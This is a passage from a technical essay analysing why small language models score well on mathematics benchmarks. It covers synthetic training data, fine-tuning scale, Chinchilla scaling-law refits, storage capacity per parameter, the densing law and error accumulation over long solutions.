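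- Larger models wrote the synthetic text. Abdin and colleagues say that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, and the formula $6ND$ leaves out whatever compute went into GPT-4.

The comparison shows that something about the data and training has a very large effect at fixed compute, but it doesn't show that data quality is the cause.

Phi-4 and Llama-2 70B are a second pair with about the same pretraining compute. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, while Llama-2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion, so both come to $8.4\times10^{23}$ operations. Phi-4 scored 80.4% on MATH and Llama-2 70B scored 13.5%. The same differences apply as in the first pair, and the releases were 17 months apart, but the model a fifth of the size scored 67 points higher.

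Microsoft's own comparison with Llama-2 in the Phi-3 report is weaker than either pair. It plots error against model size on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, not mathematics in particular. The Llama-2 models share their training text, but the four Phi models (phi-1.5, phi-2, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-small) differ in dataset version, amount of text and date as well as size. Phi-3-small also has a different tokenizer and attention design. Each Phi model scores better than the one before it, but the slope of the line can't separate the effects of these differences. A clean test would train models of the same size on both kinds of text and change nothing else.

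### Synthetic text against web text

Microsoft came closer to such a test while choosing Phi-4's data mixture. Abdin and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. They kept a quarter of the text the same (code and acquired sources) and varied the rest. The table shows how many percentage points each mixture scored above or below the one they chose.

| Contents of the other three quarters | GSM8K | MATH | TriviaQA |
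|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | +2.1 | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | +1.5 | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Synthetic text and web pages | −0.7 | −0.7 | +6.9 |
| All three in equal parts | −5.8 | −5.4 | +3.3 |

More synthetic text helped with mathematics and web pages helped with facts, as the Phi team would predict. But the effects were modest. The best and worst mixtures differed by 8 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH, compared with the 68 points between Phi-3-mini and Llama-2 7B. The experiment probably understates the value of synthetic text, because every run included some and even the worst mixture contained a lot. However, Abdin and colleagues observed that the gap between the synthetic-heavy mixtures and the chosen one largely closed after fine-tuning.

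The Phi-4 report also compares pairs of models trained for the same number of tokens. One model in each pair saw the synthetic text 4 times and the other saw it 12 times, with new web pages filling the rest of the first model's training. The models that saw it 12 times scored higher on MMLU. This is a surprising result about repetition, but it is limited evidence about mathematics because MMLU covers many other subjects.

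A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text beat Phi-3-medium by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on MATH, but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. The synthetic text included sources new since Phi-3, so the math gains could come from the newer text rather than from leaving out web pages.

*It's All Training* has a better controlled design. PleIAs trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same architecture and number of training steps. The first learned from SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of questions, reasoning and answers built mainly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, the second from English Wikipedia, and the third from educational PDF documents. The two models trained on ordinary text couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, so PleIAs fine-tuned them on chat data and exam questions before comparing the three.

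| Pretraining text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The comparison with Wikipedia is the most informative because much of SYNTH is Wikipedia material in another form. Rewriting it as questions and reasoned answers added 16 points on the multiple-choice tests. But guessing among four options gives a score of 25%, and the other two models scored close to that, so they had learned almost nothing that these tests could measure. The gain may reflect how little ordinary text teaches a very small model about answering questions more than it reflects the quality of the text. PleIAs's generators also learned from examples supplied by a frontier model.

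None of the 30 tests is specifically about mathematics. The nearest evidence is a run in which PleIAs removed the reasoning from SYNTH and kept the questions and answers. The multiple-choice average barely changed (41.8%), but the score on NuclearQA, which PleIAs groups under domain reasoning, fell from 45% to 35%. PleIAs ran each version only once, so a 10-point change on one test is suggestive at best.

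*It's All Training* also criticizes the early Phi models for relying on one template, the textbook, which it argues makes the training text too uniform on the surface. PleIAs attributes Microsoft's return to web pages after phi-1.5 to this uniformity. The Phi-4 report instead says that models trained only on synthetic text knew too few facts and hallucinated more, and both explanations could be true.

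### Which sources help

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, worked with openly available text, so it is possible to see what went in. They trained models from scratch on a collection of datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. They then measured each model's loss (how badly it predicts text) on sample texts for mathematics, code and general knowledge. The value of dataset $j$ is the rise in loss when it is missing:

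$$\Delta_j = \text{loss without } j - \text{loss with everything}.$$

Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, reduced performance the most in all three areas. It hurt performance in mathematics more than leaving out OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, did. Code data helped with mathematics more than mathematical data helped with code, and Wikipedia helped little with either.

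This seems to contradict Microsoft's finding that web pages add little to reasoning. One explanation is that FineWeb-Edu already follows the first half of the Phi recipe, since its makers kept only pages that a classifier rated as educational. Another is a bias in the test. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample texts with the same classifier, so the samples probably resemble FineWeb-Edu more than they resemble a typical mathematics page. Loss also only roughly predicts whether a model can solve problems.

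Their other comparison is more useful here. They fine-tuned their own models and several competing open models on the same collection of worked solutions in mathematics, science and code.

| Model | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 362M | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1-360M | 359M | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71B | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.48B | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 949M | 57.8 | 68.5 |

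The first two models are useful to compare because they are almost the same size and their developers pretrained them on similar amounts of text (4 trillion tokens for SmolLM2 and 4.2 trillion for MobileLLM-R1). After the same final fine-tuning, the MobileLLM-R1 model scored more than three times as high on both tests. The two had different instruction tuning before that, and Zhao and colleagues also put their models through an extra stage with added mathematics and code. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that earlier training text matters in its own right. It is again unclear how much of the advantage comes from quality and how much from a larger share of mathematics.

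The results for the larger models are easy to overstate. The paper's introduction cites a MATH score five times that of a small OLMo model. After OLMo-2 1B received the same fine-tuning, it scored only 4.8 points lower on MATH. Most of the fivefold lead came from the fine-tuning, which any developer could have applied to either model.

The order of the training data can also matter. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 68.5% on GSM8K when they fine-tuned it on general instructions first and worked solutions second, but 53.1% when they mixed the same material into one stage. MATH scores hardly differed (57.8% and 56.2%), so the mixed version may have learned to answer easy questions too briefly rather than lost any ability.

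### A million worked problems

Fine-tuning data is easier to study than pretraining data because a fine-tuning run takes little enough compute to repeat at many dataset sizes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that tested types of error, did this with Llama-2 7B in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. They had GPT-4 Turbo create new questions from those in the GSM8K and MATH training sets, check each one by trying to solve it, and then write a step-by-step solution. They fine-tuned a separate model for each benchmark.

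The model scored 26.7% on GSM8K when trained on 940 real questions, 50.2% with 7,500, and 82.6% with 960,000 synthetic ones. Each doubling of the data added about 8 points up to 7,500 questions and nearly 5 points after that. On MATH, the gain per doubling increased, from 1.4 points at first to more than 5 between 7,500 and 480,000 questions, where the score reached 40.6%. Scores on both benchmarks were still rising with the largest training sets.

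Phi-3-mini scored 82.5% and 41.3% on the same two tests. Llama-2 7B had no special pretraining text and still caught up with Phi-3-mini through fine-tuning alone. Phi-3-mini is still more impressive because it is half the size and got both scores as a single general model. But its scores on these tests don't prove that pretraining on textbook-like text is necessary.

The gains also took little compute. The team's most compute-intensive run, with Llama-2 70B and 960,000 examples, took 1,900 GPU hours. That is about a thousandth of the hours Meta used to pretrain the model, though the team had newer chips. The figure doesn't include the compute GPT-4 Turbo used to write the examples.

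The next table compares three base models before and after this fine-tuning. Llemma 7B had extra pretraining on mathematics.

| Base model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.6 | 82.6 | 2.5 | 40.6 |
| Llemma 7B | 36.4 | 84.2 | 18.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 56.8 | 90.6 | 13.5 | 52.8 |

Llemma's lead over Llama-2 7B shrank after fine-tuning, from 22 points to less than 2 on GSM8K and from 15.5 to 6.6 on MATH. Mathematical pretraining still helped on MATH, the harder test, but enough fine-tuning removed most of its advantage.

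Phi-4 shows a similar pattern. After pretraining only, it led Phi-3-medium by 8.9 points on MATH and 2.2 on GSM8K. The finished models were 36 points apart on MATH (80.4% and 44.6%). Abdin and colleagues used different prompts for the two comparisons, and Phi-3-medium had scored 53.1% in an earlier Microsoft test, so the true difference between the finished models may be nearer 27 points, which is still about three times the lead after pretraining. Although the Phi-4 report emphasizes pretraining text, most of the improvement on MATH seems to have come after pretraining.

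More examples don't help much if they are the wrong kind. Li and colleagues tested versions of their 70-billion-parameter model, each trained on 480,000 examples, on a Hungarian school-leaving exam with 33 problems. The version trained on GSM8K-style examples scored 22%, the one trained on MATH-style examples scored 59%, and the one trained on an equal mixture scored 65%, just below GPT-4's 68%. Apart from the noise in such a short exam, the 43-point spread therefore comes entirely from what the training problems were about.

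The two Microsoft-affiliated teams disagree about whether synthetic questions are as good as human ones. Li and colleagues found almost no difference with 7,500 GSM8K examples of each kind (49.5% with synthetic questions and 50.2% with real ones). Abdin and colleagues, the Phi-4 team, found human questions substantially more effective, but published no figures for the comparison. Scale may explain the disagreement. A few thousand new questions modelled on a few thousand real ones can be nearly as varied as the originals, but the Phi-4 team had collected tens of millions of human problems and solutions, and rewriting old questions adds less variety than finding new ones.

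### A corpus made for mathematics

Limite 1B takes the idea further than Phi did. Prignano and colleagues assembled 346 billion tokens of text for a model meant to do little besides mathematics, and used 236 billion of them. Problems with solutions make up 46% of the corpus. Synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and teacher-student conversations make up 19%, and filtered web pages make up the remaining 35%. About two fifths of the web portion is synthetic rewrites, so at least a third of the corpus is synthetic before counting the synthetic problems.

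The team took random samples from each source and had a language model check them for mathematical and logical errors. When a problem came with a solution, the language model also solved the problem itself and compared its answer with the one given. The team then chose which sources to include based on their estimated error rates. They kept the web pages mainly for their varied language, so that the model being trained would understand problems phrased in different ways.

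Pretraining the base model took roughly $1.5\times10^{21}$ operations, less than a fiftieth of what Llama-2 7B needed. The base model scored 80.5% on GSM8K, compared with 14.6% for Llama-2 7B, which has seven times the parameters. On MATH-500, the base model scored 60.7%, or 73.4% when the prompt started its reasoning.

Limite's pretraining already contains the sort of material that other developers save for fine-tuning, so this result does not show that pretraining quality beats fine-tuning. If the portion of the corpus used had the same proportions as the whole, the model was trained on about 109 billion tokens of problems with solutions. The 960,000 examples that Li and colleagues used would come to about half a billion tokens, at a generous 500 tokens each. The two stages now overlap, and the total amount of worked mathematics may predict a small model's score better than the stage in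 which it appears.

This corpus did not produce strong AIME results by itself. The base model scored 3.3% on AIME 2026, or 16.9% with thinking, and the averaged version, which had extra training on the best data, reached only about 34%. The finished model scored 94.0%. Its post-training started from the base model rather than the averaged one, so it added about 77 points to the score with thinking. A teacher model and reinforcement learning both contributed to that gain. Good pretraining text can make a one-billion-parameter model competent at GSM8K and fairly good at MATH, but there is no example so far of it producing a high AIME score without further help.

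Large models can learn from the same kinds of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, describes pretraining documents containing a problem, a long solution by Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-120B, and the answer. Its developers also generated tutoring dialogues in which a teacher model is given the final answer but must not reveal it, and kept the student's reasoning as training text. According to *It's All Training*, many frontier laboratories now add similar reasoning to their pretraining data. Better text therefore explains much of small models' large improvement from 2023 to 2026, but it is a poor explanation for the remaining gap with frontier models, unless the frontier laboratories' private data is much better than anything the open developers have.

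## What more parameters buy

Extra parameters improve both a model's mathematics and its recall of facts, but so far developers have found substitutes for them only in mathematics. A small model trained on enough worked problems can match an ordinary model many times its size on school-level tests. Scores on rare facts still follow parameter count closely, and newer models do no better than older ones of the same size. Weaker recall of rare facts may explain some of small models' deficit on research questions, though the evidence for that is weaker.

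### The Chinchilla law

The standard formula for the effect of size comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Their formula for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is

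$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. With these values, doubling the parameters reduces $A/N^{\alpha}$ by about a fifth.

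Hoffmann and colleagues advised developers to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, rather than parameters alone. They tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion, but four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the advice to the formula's two exponents being nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant at any compute budget.

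The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original figures, then refitted the formula. Their constants are $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $B=2085.43$, $\alpha=0.3478$ and $\beta=0.3658$.

Hoffmann and colleagues rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The original fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, close to the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

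### Phi-3-mini and Llama-2 70B

With the original constants, Phi-3-mini's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.225 + 0.128 = 2.04, and Llama-2 70B's is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.148 = 1.92. The next table gives the refit's penalties and the GSM8K scores that Microsoft and Meta reported.

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss, refit | Loss, original | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.224 | 0.055 | 2.10 | 2.04 | 82.5% |
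| Llama-2 7B | 0.182 | 0.066 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 14.6% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.081 | 0.066 | 1.96 | 1.92 | 56.8% |

Both versions predict a loss 0.12 to 0.13 lower for Llama-2 70B than for Phi-3-mini, so Llama-2 70B should give the correct next token a probability about 13 or 14% higher on a typical token. In the refit, Phi-3-mini's extra training text lowers its predicted loss by only 0.011. Even with unlimited text, a model of its size would have a predicted loss of 2.04, still higher than Llama-2 70B's.

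On GSM8K the order is reversed. Phi-3-mini scored 26 points higher than Llama-2 70B, and still led by 20 points on the new problems that Scale AI commissioned to check for leaks. The formula even ranks Phi-3-mini slightly below Llama-2 7B, which solved about one in seven GSM8K problems.

This doesn't refute the formula, because its constants apply to one source of text. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* points out that scaling laws assume a "fixed" source. The source matters a good deal. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) puts the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another, although the fitting method also differed.

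The formula also predicts loss on general text, which is a poor measure of mathematical ability. Only a few tokens in a written solution depend on getting a calculation right. In the milk problem from GSM8K, a model has to produce 50 after "68 − 18 =", but most of the surrounding words are easy to guess. A larger model can have a lower average loss because it predicts names, dates and turns of phrase better, even if it is no better at subtraction.

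Both predictions are also extrapolations. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the reconstructed runs, which stop at 16 billion parameters and 0.32 trillion tokens. Llama-2 70B has four times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and Phi-3-mini was trained on ten times as much text as any of them. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models keep learning in extremely long training runs, but more slowly than the formula predicts, so the predicted loss of 2.10 for Phi-3-mini is probably too low. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that more flexible methods fit even the original runs better than the formula does, though they lead to similar advice on dividing compute between model size and training text.

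### Same family, different sizes

Comparing models from one family that learned from the same text isolates the effect of size better, and Llama-2 is the best case here. The next table compares its 7B and 70B versions before and after fine-tuning on worked solutions. The world-knowledge scores are Meta's, as cited in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). The fine-tuned scores come from two studies described earlier, one using ordinary worked solutions and the other using 960,000 synthetic ones. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, which corrects for the ceiling at 100%.

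| Test | 7B | 70B | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge, base model | 48.9 | 63.6 | 14.7 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, base model | 14.6 | 56.8 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, ordinary solutions | 52.6 | 81.4 | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K, 960,000 synthetic solutions | 82.6 | 90.6 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| MATH, base model | 2.5 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 1.8 |
| MATH, 960,000 synthetic solutions | 40.6 | 52.8 | 12.2 | 0.5 |

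In the base models, ten times as many parameters helped much more with mathematics than with general knowledge. But most of the advantage in mathematics disappeared once both models had been trained on enough worked problems. The gain in log-odds also fell, by about two thirds on GSM8K and almost three quarters on MATH, so scores approaching 100% can't explain the change. The larger model had probably learned methods from ordinary web text that the smaller one learned only from worked problems.

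Size has a similar effect on simpler mathematics. *EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis and Frey, 2025) tested 23 models on everyday questions, such as the price of a $40 shirt after a 20% discount and then another 10%. Pythia is a family of research models trained on the same text, and its score rose from 1.9% at 14 million parameters to 16.8% at 1.4 billion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 88.3% with about a third as many parameters as the largest of these Pythia models. More parameters helped within the Pythia family, but the change of family and training mattered far more.

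The Phi-3 family is harder to interpret because its three models differ in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smallest one on MATH (34.6% against 41.3%), but it also has its own tokenizer, uses a sparser form of attention in half its layers, and was trained on an extra 10% of multilingual text. It beat the smallest model on nearly every other test in Microsoft's report, so its lower MATH score is more likely due to something particular to that model, or to a prompt with no solved examples, than to its size.

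The 3.8B and 14B models allow a cleaner comparison because Microsoft gave them the same tokenizer and architecture and trained them on the same data, with slightly more passes for the larger one. The larger model has nearly four times as many parameters and scored 8.5 points higher on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH and 9.9 on TriviaQA. In log-odds, these gains are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so size again helped with mathematics at least as much as with factual recall.

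Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, from February 2026, extends the comparison to harder tests. This comparison is less controlled than the Llama-2 one because the Qwen3.5 models may have been trained on different text. Prignano and colleagues took the scores in the first three rows from MathArena's leaderboard or the developer, and Xu and colleagues collected those in the other two from published results.

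| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Larger model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 89.7 | 91.7 (27B) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| HMMT Feb. 2026 | 72.9 | 81.1 (27B) | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Apex Shortlist | 32.5 | 52.1 (27B) | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 48.7 | 80.9 (397B) | 32.2 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.2 | 88.4 (397B) | 12.2 | 0.9 |

Increasing model size from 4 to 27 billion parameters raises scores more on harder competitions, even when the gain is measured in log-odds. The gain was 20 points on the Apex Shortlist but very small on AIME, so AIME scores alone understate the effect of size. But better training could produce a similar gain without more parameters. Limite, with one billion parameters, scored 50.8% on the Apex Shortlist, only slightly less than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

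### How much a parameter can store

Facts are different because a model has to store each one. A model can work out 17 × 24 from general rules, but no rule gives the year a particular museum opened. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much models can store by training them on English biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, plus a working city determined by the employer. The researchers then calculated how many bits of information a model needed to recall the facts as accurately as it did.

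Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. At that rate, Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters could hold 7.6 billion bits. The facts about one invented person take up about 48 bits, not counting the name, so Phi-3-mini could store the facts about roughly 160 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model could in principle hold all of it, and Phi-3-mini about half.

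Real models fall well short of this, because a model reaches 2 bits per parameter only if each fact appears about 1,000 times during training, in any wording. At 100 appearances, capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter. The capital of the United States might appear a million times in a web crawl, but a lemma from a specialised research paper may appear only a handful of times. Capacity is therefore unlikely to limit a small model on school mathematics, which textbooks repeat often, and much more likely to limit it on the research literature.

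Compressing a model can also reduce its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss when each parameter was stored in 8 bits, but at 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. If that figure applies to the 4-bit version of Phi-3-mini that runs on a phone, the model can hold about a third of a gigabyte of knowledge.

Other methods give different constants. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on random sequences, which can only be memorised because they contain no patterns. They estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 1.7 GB for Phi-3-mini. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of models memorising random labels. The constant evidently depends on the task and the model, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly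 in proportion to size.

Even the highest capacity estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, comes to only about 0.004 bits per token when spread over Phi-3-mini's 3.3 trillion training tokens. A model can therefore memorise only a small fraction of its training text, and must get most of its predictions from general patterns. Morris and colleagues observed this directly in their models, which memorised text until they reached capacity and then memorised less of it as they began to generalise.

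### Scores on factual questions

Extra parameters let a model store more facts, which helps on tests such as TriviaQA. In Microsoft's tests, Mixtral scored 82.2% on TriviaQA and Phi-3-mini scored 64.0%, although Phi-3-mini beat Mixtral by 18 points on the math test GSM8K. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token, but it can store facts in all 47 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts had only 1.3 times less capacity than an ordinary model of the same total size, while using 8.8% of its parameters at a time. By that estimate, Mixtral can store roughly ten times as much as Phi-3-mini.

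The model with ten times the storage scored only 18 points higher because quiz questions mostly concern well-known facts, which appear many times even in small models' training text. Microsoft also filtered facts out of Phi-3-mini's training text, which explains some of the difference.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) uses a test of much more obscure facts. Its 1,400 questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, cover subjects such as the founding years of museums and sports clubs and the specialities of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variation in scores. Ten times as many parameters added about 15 percentage points. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the active count.

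Reasoning at length was a poor substitute for stored facts. In 30 pairs of models with and without a thinking mode, thinking added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure tier. Writing out steps can help a model retrieve a fact it recalls unreliably, but can't supply one it never stored.

### Does reasoning need fewer parameters than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues used this difference to explain why VibeThinker-3B did so well in competitions. Their "Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis" proposes that training can compress reasoning with checkable answers into few parameters, because such reasoning depends on a small set of reusable skills, such as searching, respecting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. They argue that general knowledge needs many parameters because it covers a huge number of separate facts and concepts.

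Their main evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. VibeThinker-3B beat Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026 but scored only 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%. Having VibeThinker-3B check the main claims in 32 of its own attempts took more compute but raised its GPQA-Diamond score only to 72.9%.

GPQA-Diamond is a poor measure of stored knowledge, however, because its questions also require a lot of reasoning. In Xu and colleagues' own tables, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 81.9%, almost the same as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 (82.4%). Qwen3.5-4B scored 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B, though it is only slightly larger. Li found that, among 30 open models, parameter count explained 52% of the variation in GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 90% on the obscure-facts test. VibeThinker-3B's low score may be due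 as much to its starting point, a model specialised in programming, as to its size.

The family comparisons also count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which reasoning needs few parameters and knowledge needs many. If that were right, larger models should have gained more on knowledge than on mathematics. They gained more on mathematics in Llama-2 and Qwen3.5, and about the same on both in Phi-3. Xu and colleagues could reply that their claim is about what a small model can achieve with the right training, and that ordinary small models fall short of that limit. VibeThinker-3B supports this reply, since it scored 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, 28 points more than Qwen3.5-4B.

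The evidence suggests that size helps with both reasoning and knowledge, but that training can make up for much of a small model's disadvantage in reasoning and very little of its disadvantage in recalling rare facts.

### The hypothesis and research mathematics

Research mathematics is harder for the hypothesis to explain. Limite trails the far larger GLM 5.2 by 32 points on the May edition of ArXivMath, even though the questions have single, checkable answers and so seem to require the kind of reasoning that should compress. The hypothesis can explain this gap only by assuming that the questions depend on knowledge of the literature. That is plausible, but Xu and colleagues offer no way to decide in advance which tests depend on knowledge. Without one, a supporter could attribute every success of a small model to reasoning and every failure to missing knowledge.

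More parameters let a model store more knowledge, but they don't guarantee that it learned that knowledge in training. The scores that Prignano and colleagues published allow a rough test of this. Eleven of their models have up to 31 billion parameters and scores on both ArXivMath and the Apex Shortlist, which requires hard reasoning but little specialist knowledge. Among these models, ArXivMath scores correlate strongly with Apex scores (0.81) and only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (0.35). MUSE-Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on ArXivMath, slightly less than VibeThinker-3B.

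The departures from the trend seem to support the hypothesis more. A straight line fitted to the eleven models predicts a model's ArXivMath score from its Apex score. Limite, the smallest model, is furthest below the line, by 7 points, and Gemma 4 31B, the largest, is furthest above it, by 8. The line predicts about 38% for GLM 5.2, which scored 19 points higher. We would expect this pattern if more parameters gave models knowledge that competitions don't test. But eleven models is a small sample, GLM 5.2 is far outside their range, and its ArXivMath score came from a different grader.

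Researchers could test more directly whether missing knowledge causes the deficit. They could include in the prompt the definitions and theorems that each ArXivMath question needs, and measure how much this improves the scores of a small and a large model. If missing knowledge is the cause, the small model should improve much more and nearly catch up. If both improve equally, the small model must be weaker at reasoning, and the hypothesis would be wrong about research mathematics. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Prignano and colleagues report such an experiment.

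If a 3-billion-parameter model without internet access answered obscure factual questions as well as a model a hundred times its size, that would refute the more general claim that knowledge needs many parameters. The capacity measurements make this result very unlikely, unless today's large models leave most of their capacity unused.

### The densing law

Small models keep catching up with older large ones, and *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tries to give this a rate. It defines a model's capability density as

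$$\rho = \frac{\text{effective parameters}}{\text{actual parameters}},$$

where the effective parameters are the smallest number that a reference family of models would need to perform as well. Take Llama-2 as the reference and GSM8K-style problems as the test. Phi-3-mini beat Llama-2 70B on Scale AI's new problems, so its effective size is at least 70 billion parameters and its density at least 70/3.8, or about 18.

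The densing law is the finding that the highest density among open base models doubled about every 3.3 months. If that continues, about three months from now a developer could match today's best open model with half the parameters. The estimate is based on five common benchmarks and, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), 29 models.

The rate at which density rises depends heavily on the test, as *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges in a footnote. Phi-3-mini came out nine months after Llama-2, a period in which the law predicts that density will rise about 6.6 times. On grade-school mathematics, the gain was well above that. On TriviaQA, however, Phi-3-medium, released in spring 2024, scored 73.9%, lower than the 75.2% scored by Mistral 7B, which came out in September 2023 and has half the parameters.

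Li made the most thorough criticism, using the test of obscure facts and 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the figure Li uses, models of a fixed size should have gained 1.29 points a month, but they gained 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA-Diamond, but only 0.03 on SimpleQA, another test of facts.

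Li calls this a falsification of the densing law but accepts that the law holds for reasoning and following instructions, so the results limit its scope more than they refute it. The results are also the best support for the modest version of Xu and colleagues' hypothesis, because three years of better training raised reasoning scores at a fixed model size but did not improve recall of obscure facts.

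Even for reasoning, the rate can't continue for long. From July 2023 to September 2026, doubling every 3.3 months would multiply density by about 2,900, so a model with 24 million parameters should now match Llama-2 70B, which scores 57% on GSM8K. MobileLLM-R1-360M, which has 15 times as many parameters and specialised training in mathematics, scored 24% on the same benchmark in 2025.

Density also leaves out the compute used in training. Phi-3-mini was trained on 30 times as many tokens per parameter as Llama-2 70B, and larger models generated much of its synthetic text. Some of the rise in density therefore comes from longer training and from the parameters of other models, which the formula doesn't count.

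## Long solutions: network depth, written steps and accumulating errors

Larger models also tend to be more reliable at each step, and long solutions magnify small differences in reliability. Small models have made up much of this deficit by writing very long solutions, which lets them check and redo their work. This has greatly raised their scores on competition problems, but there is little sign that it helps on research questions.

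### From single steps to whole problems

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability $p$, and one wrong step spoils the answer. It then solves an $n$-step problem with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

| Accuracy per step | 8 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 92% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

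The longest GSM8K problems take about eight steps. The models in the last two rows are only 7 points apart at that length, but more than 50 points apart at 100 steps.

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which a model's success rate falls to $s$ after $\ln s/\ln p$ steps. When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at the same success rate. Progress that looks small on a short test can therefore greatly improve results on long problems.

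As a rough estimate, if every GSM8K problem took four steps, GPT-4's score of 92.0% would imply an accuracy of about 98% per step, and Llama-2 70B's 56.8% would imply about 87%. At those rates, GPT-4 would solve 66% of problems five times as long, and Llama-2 70B only 6%.

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds in real solutions. If a model notices and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, its effective error rate per step is $(1-p)(1-c)$. A model with 99% accuracy per step that repairs nine out of ten errors does as well over 100 steps as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none.

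Errors also cluster in hard problems. A model that is perfect on half of its problems and 98% accurate per step on the other half has an average accuracy of 99% per step. If each problem takes 100 steps, it solves 57% of them, well above the 37% in the table.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues measured reliability with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The model has to reply with only the total, with no written working.

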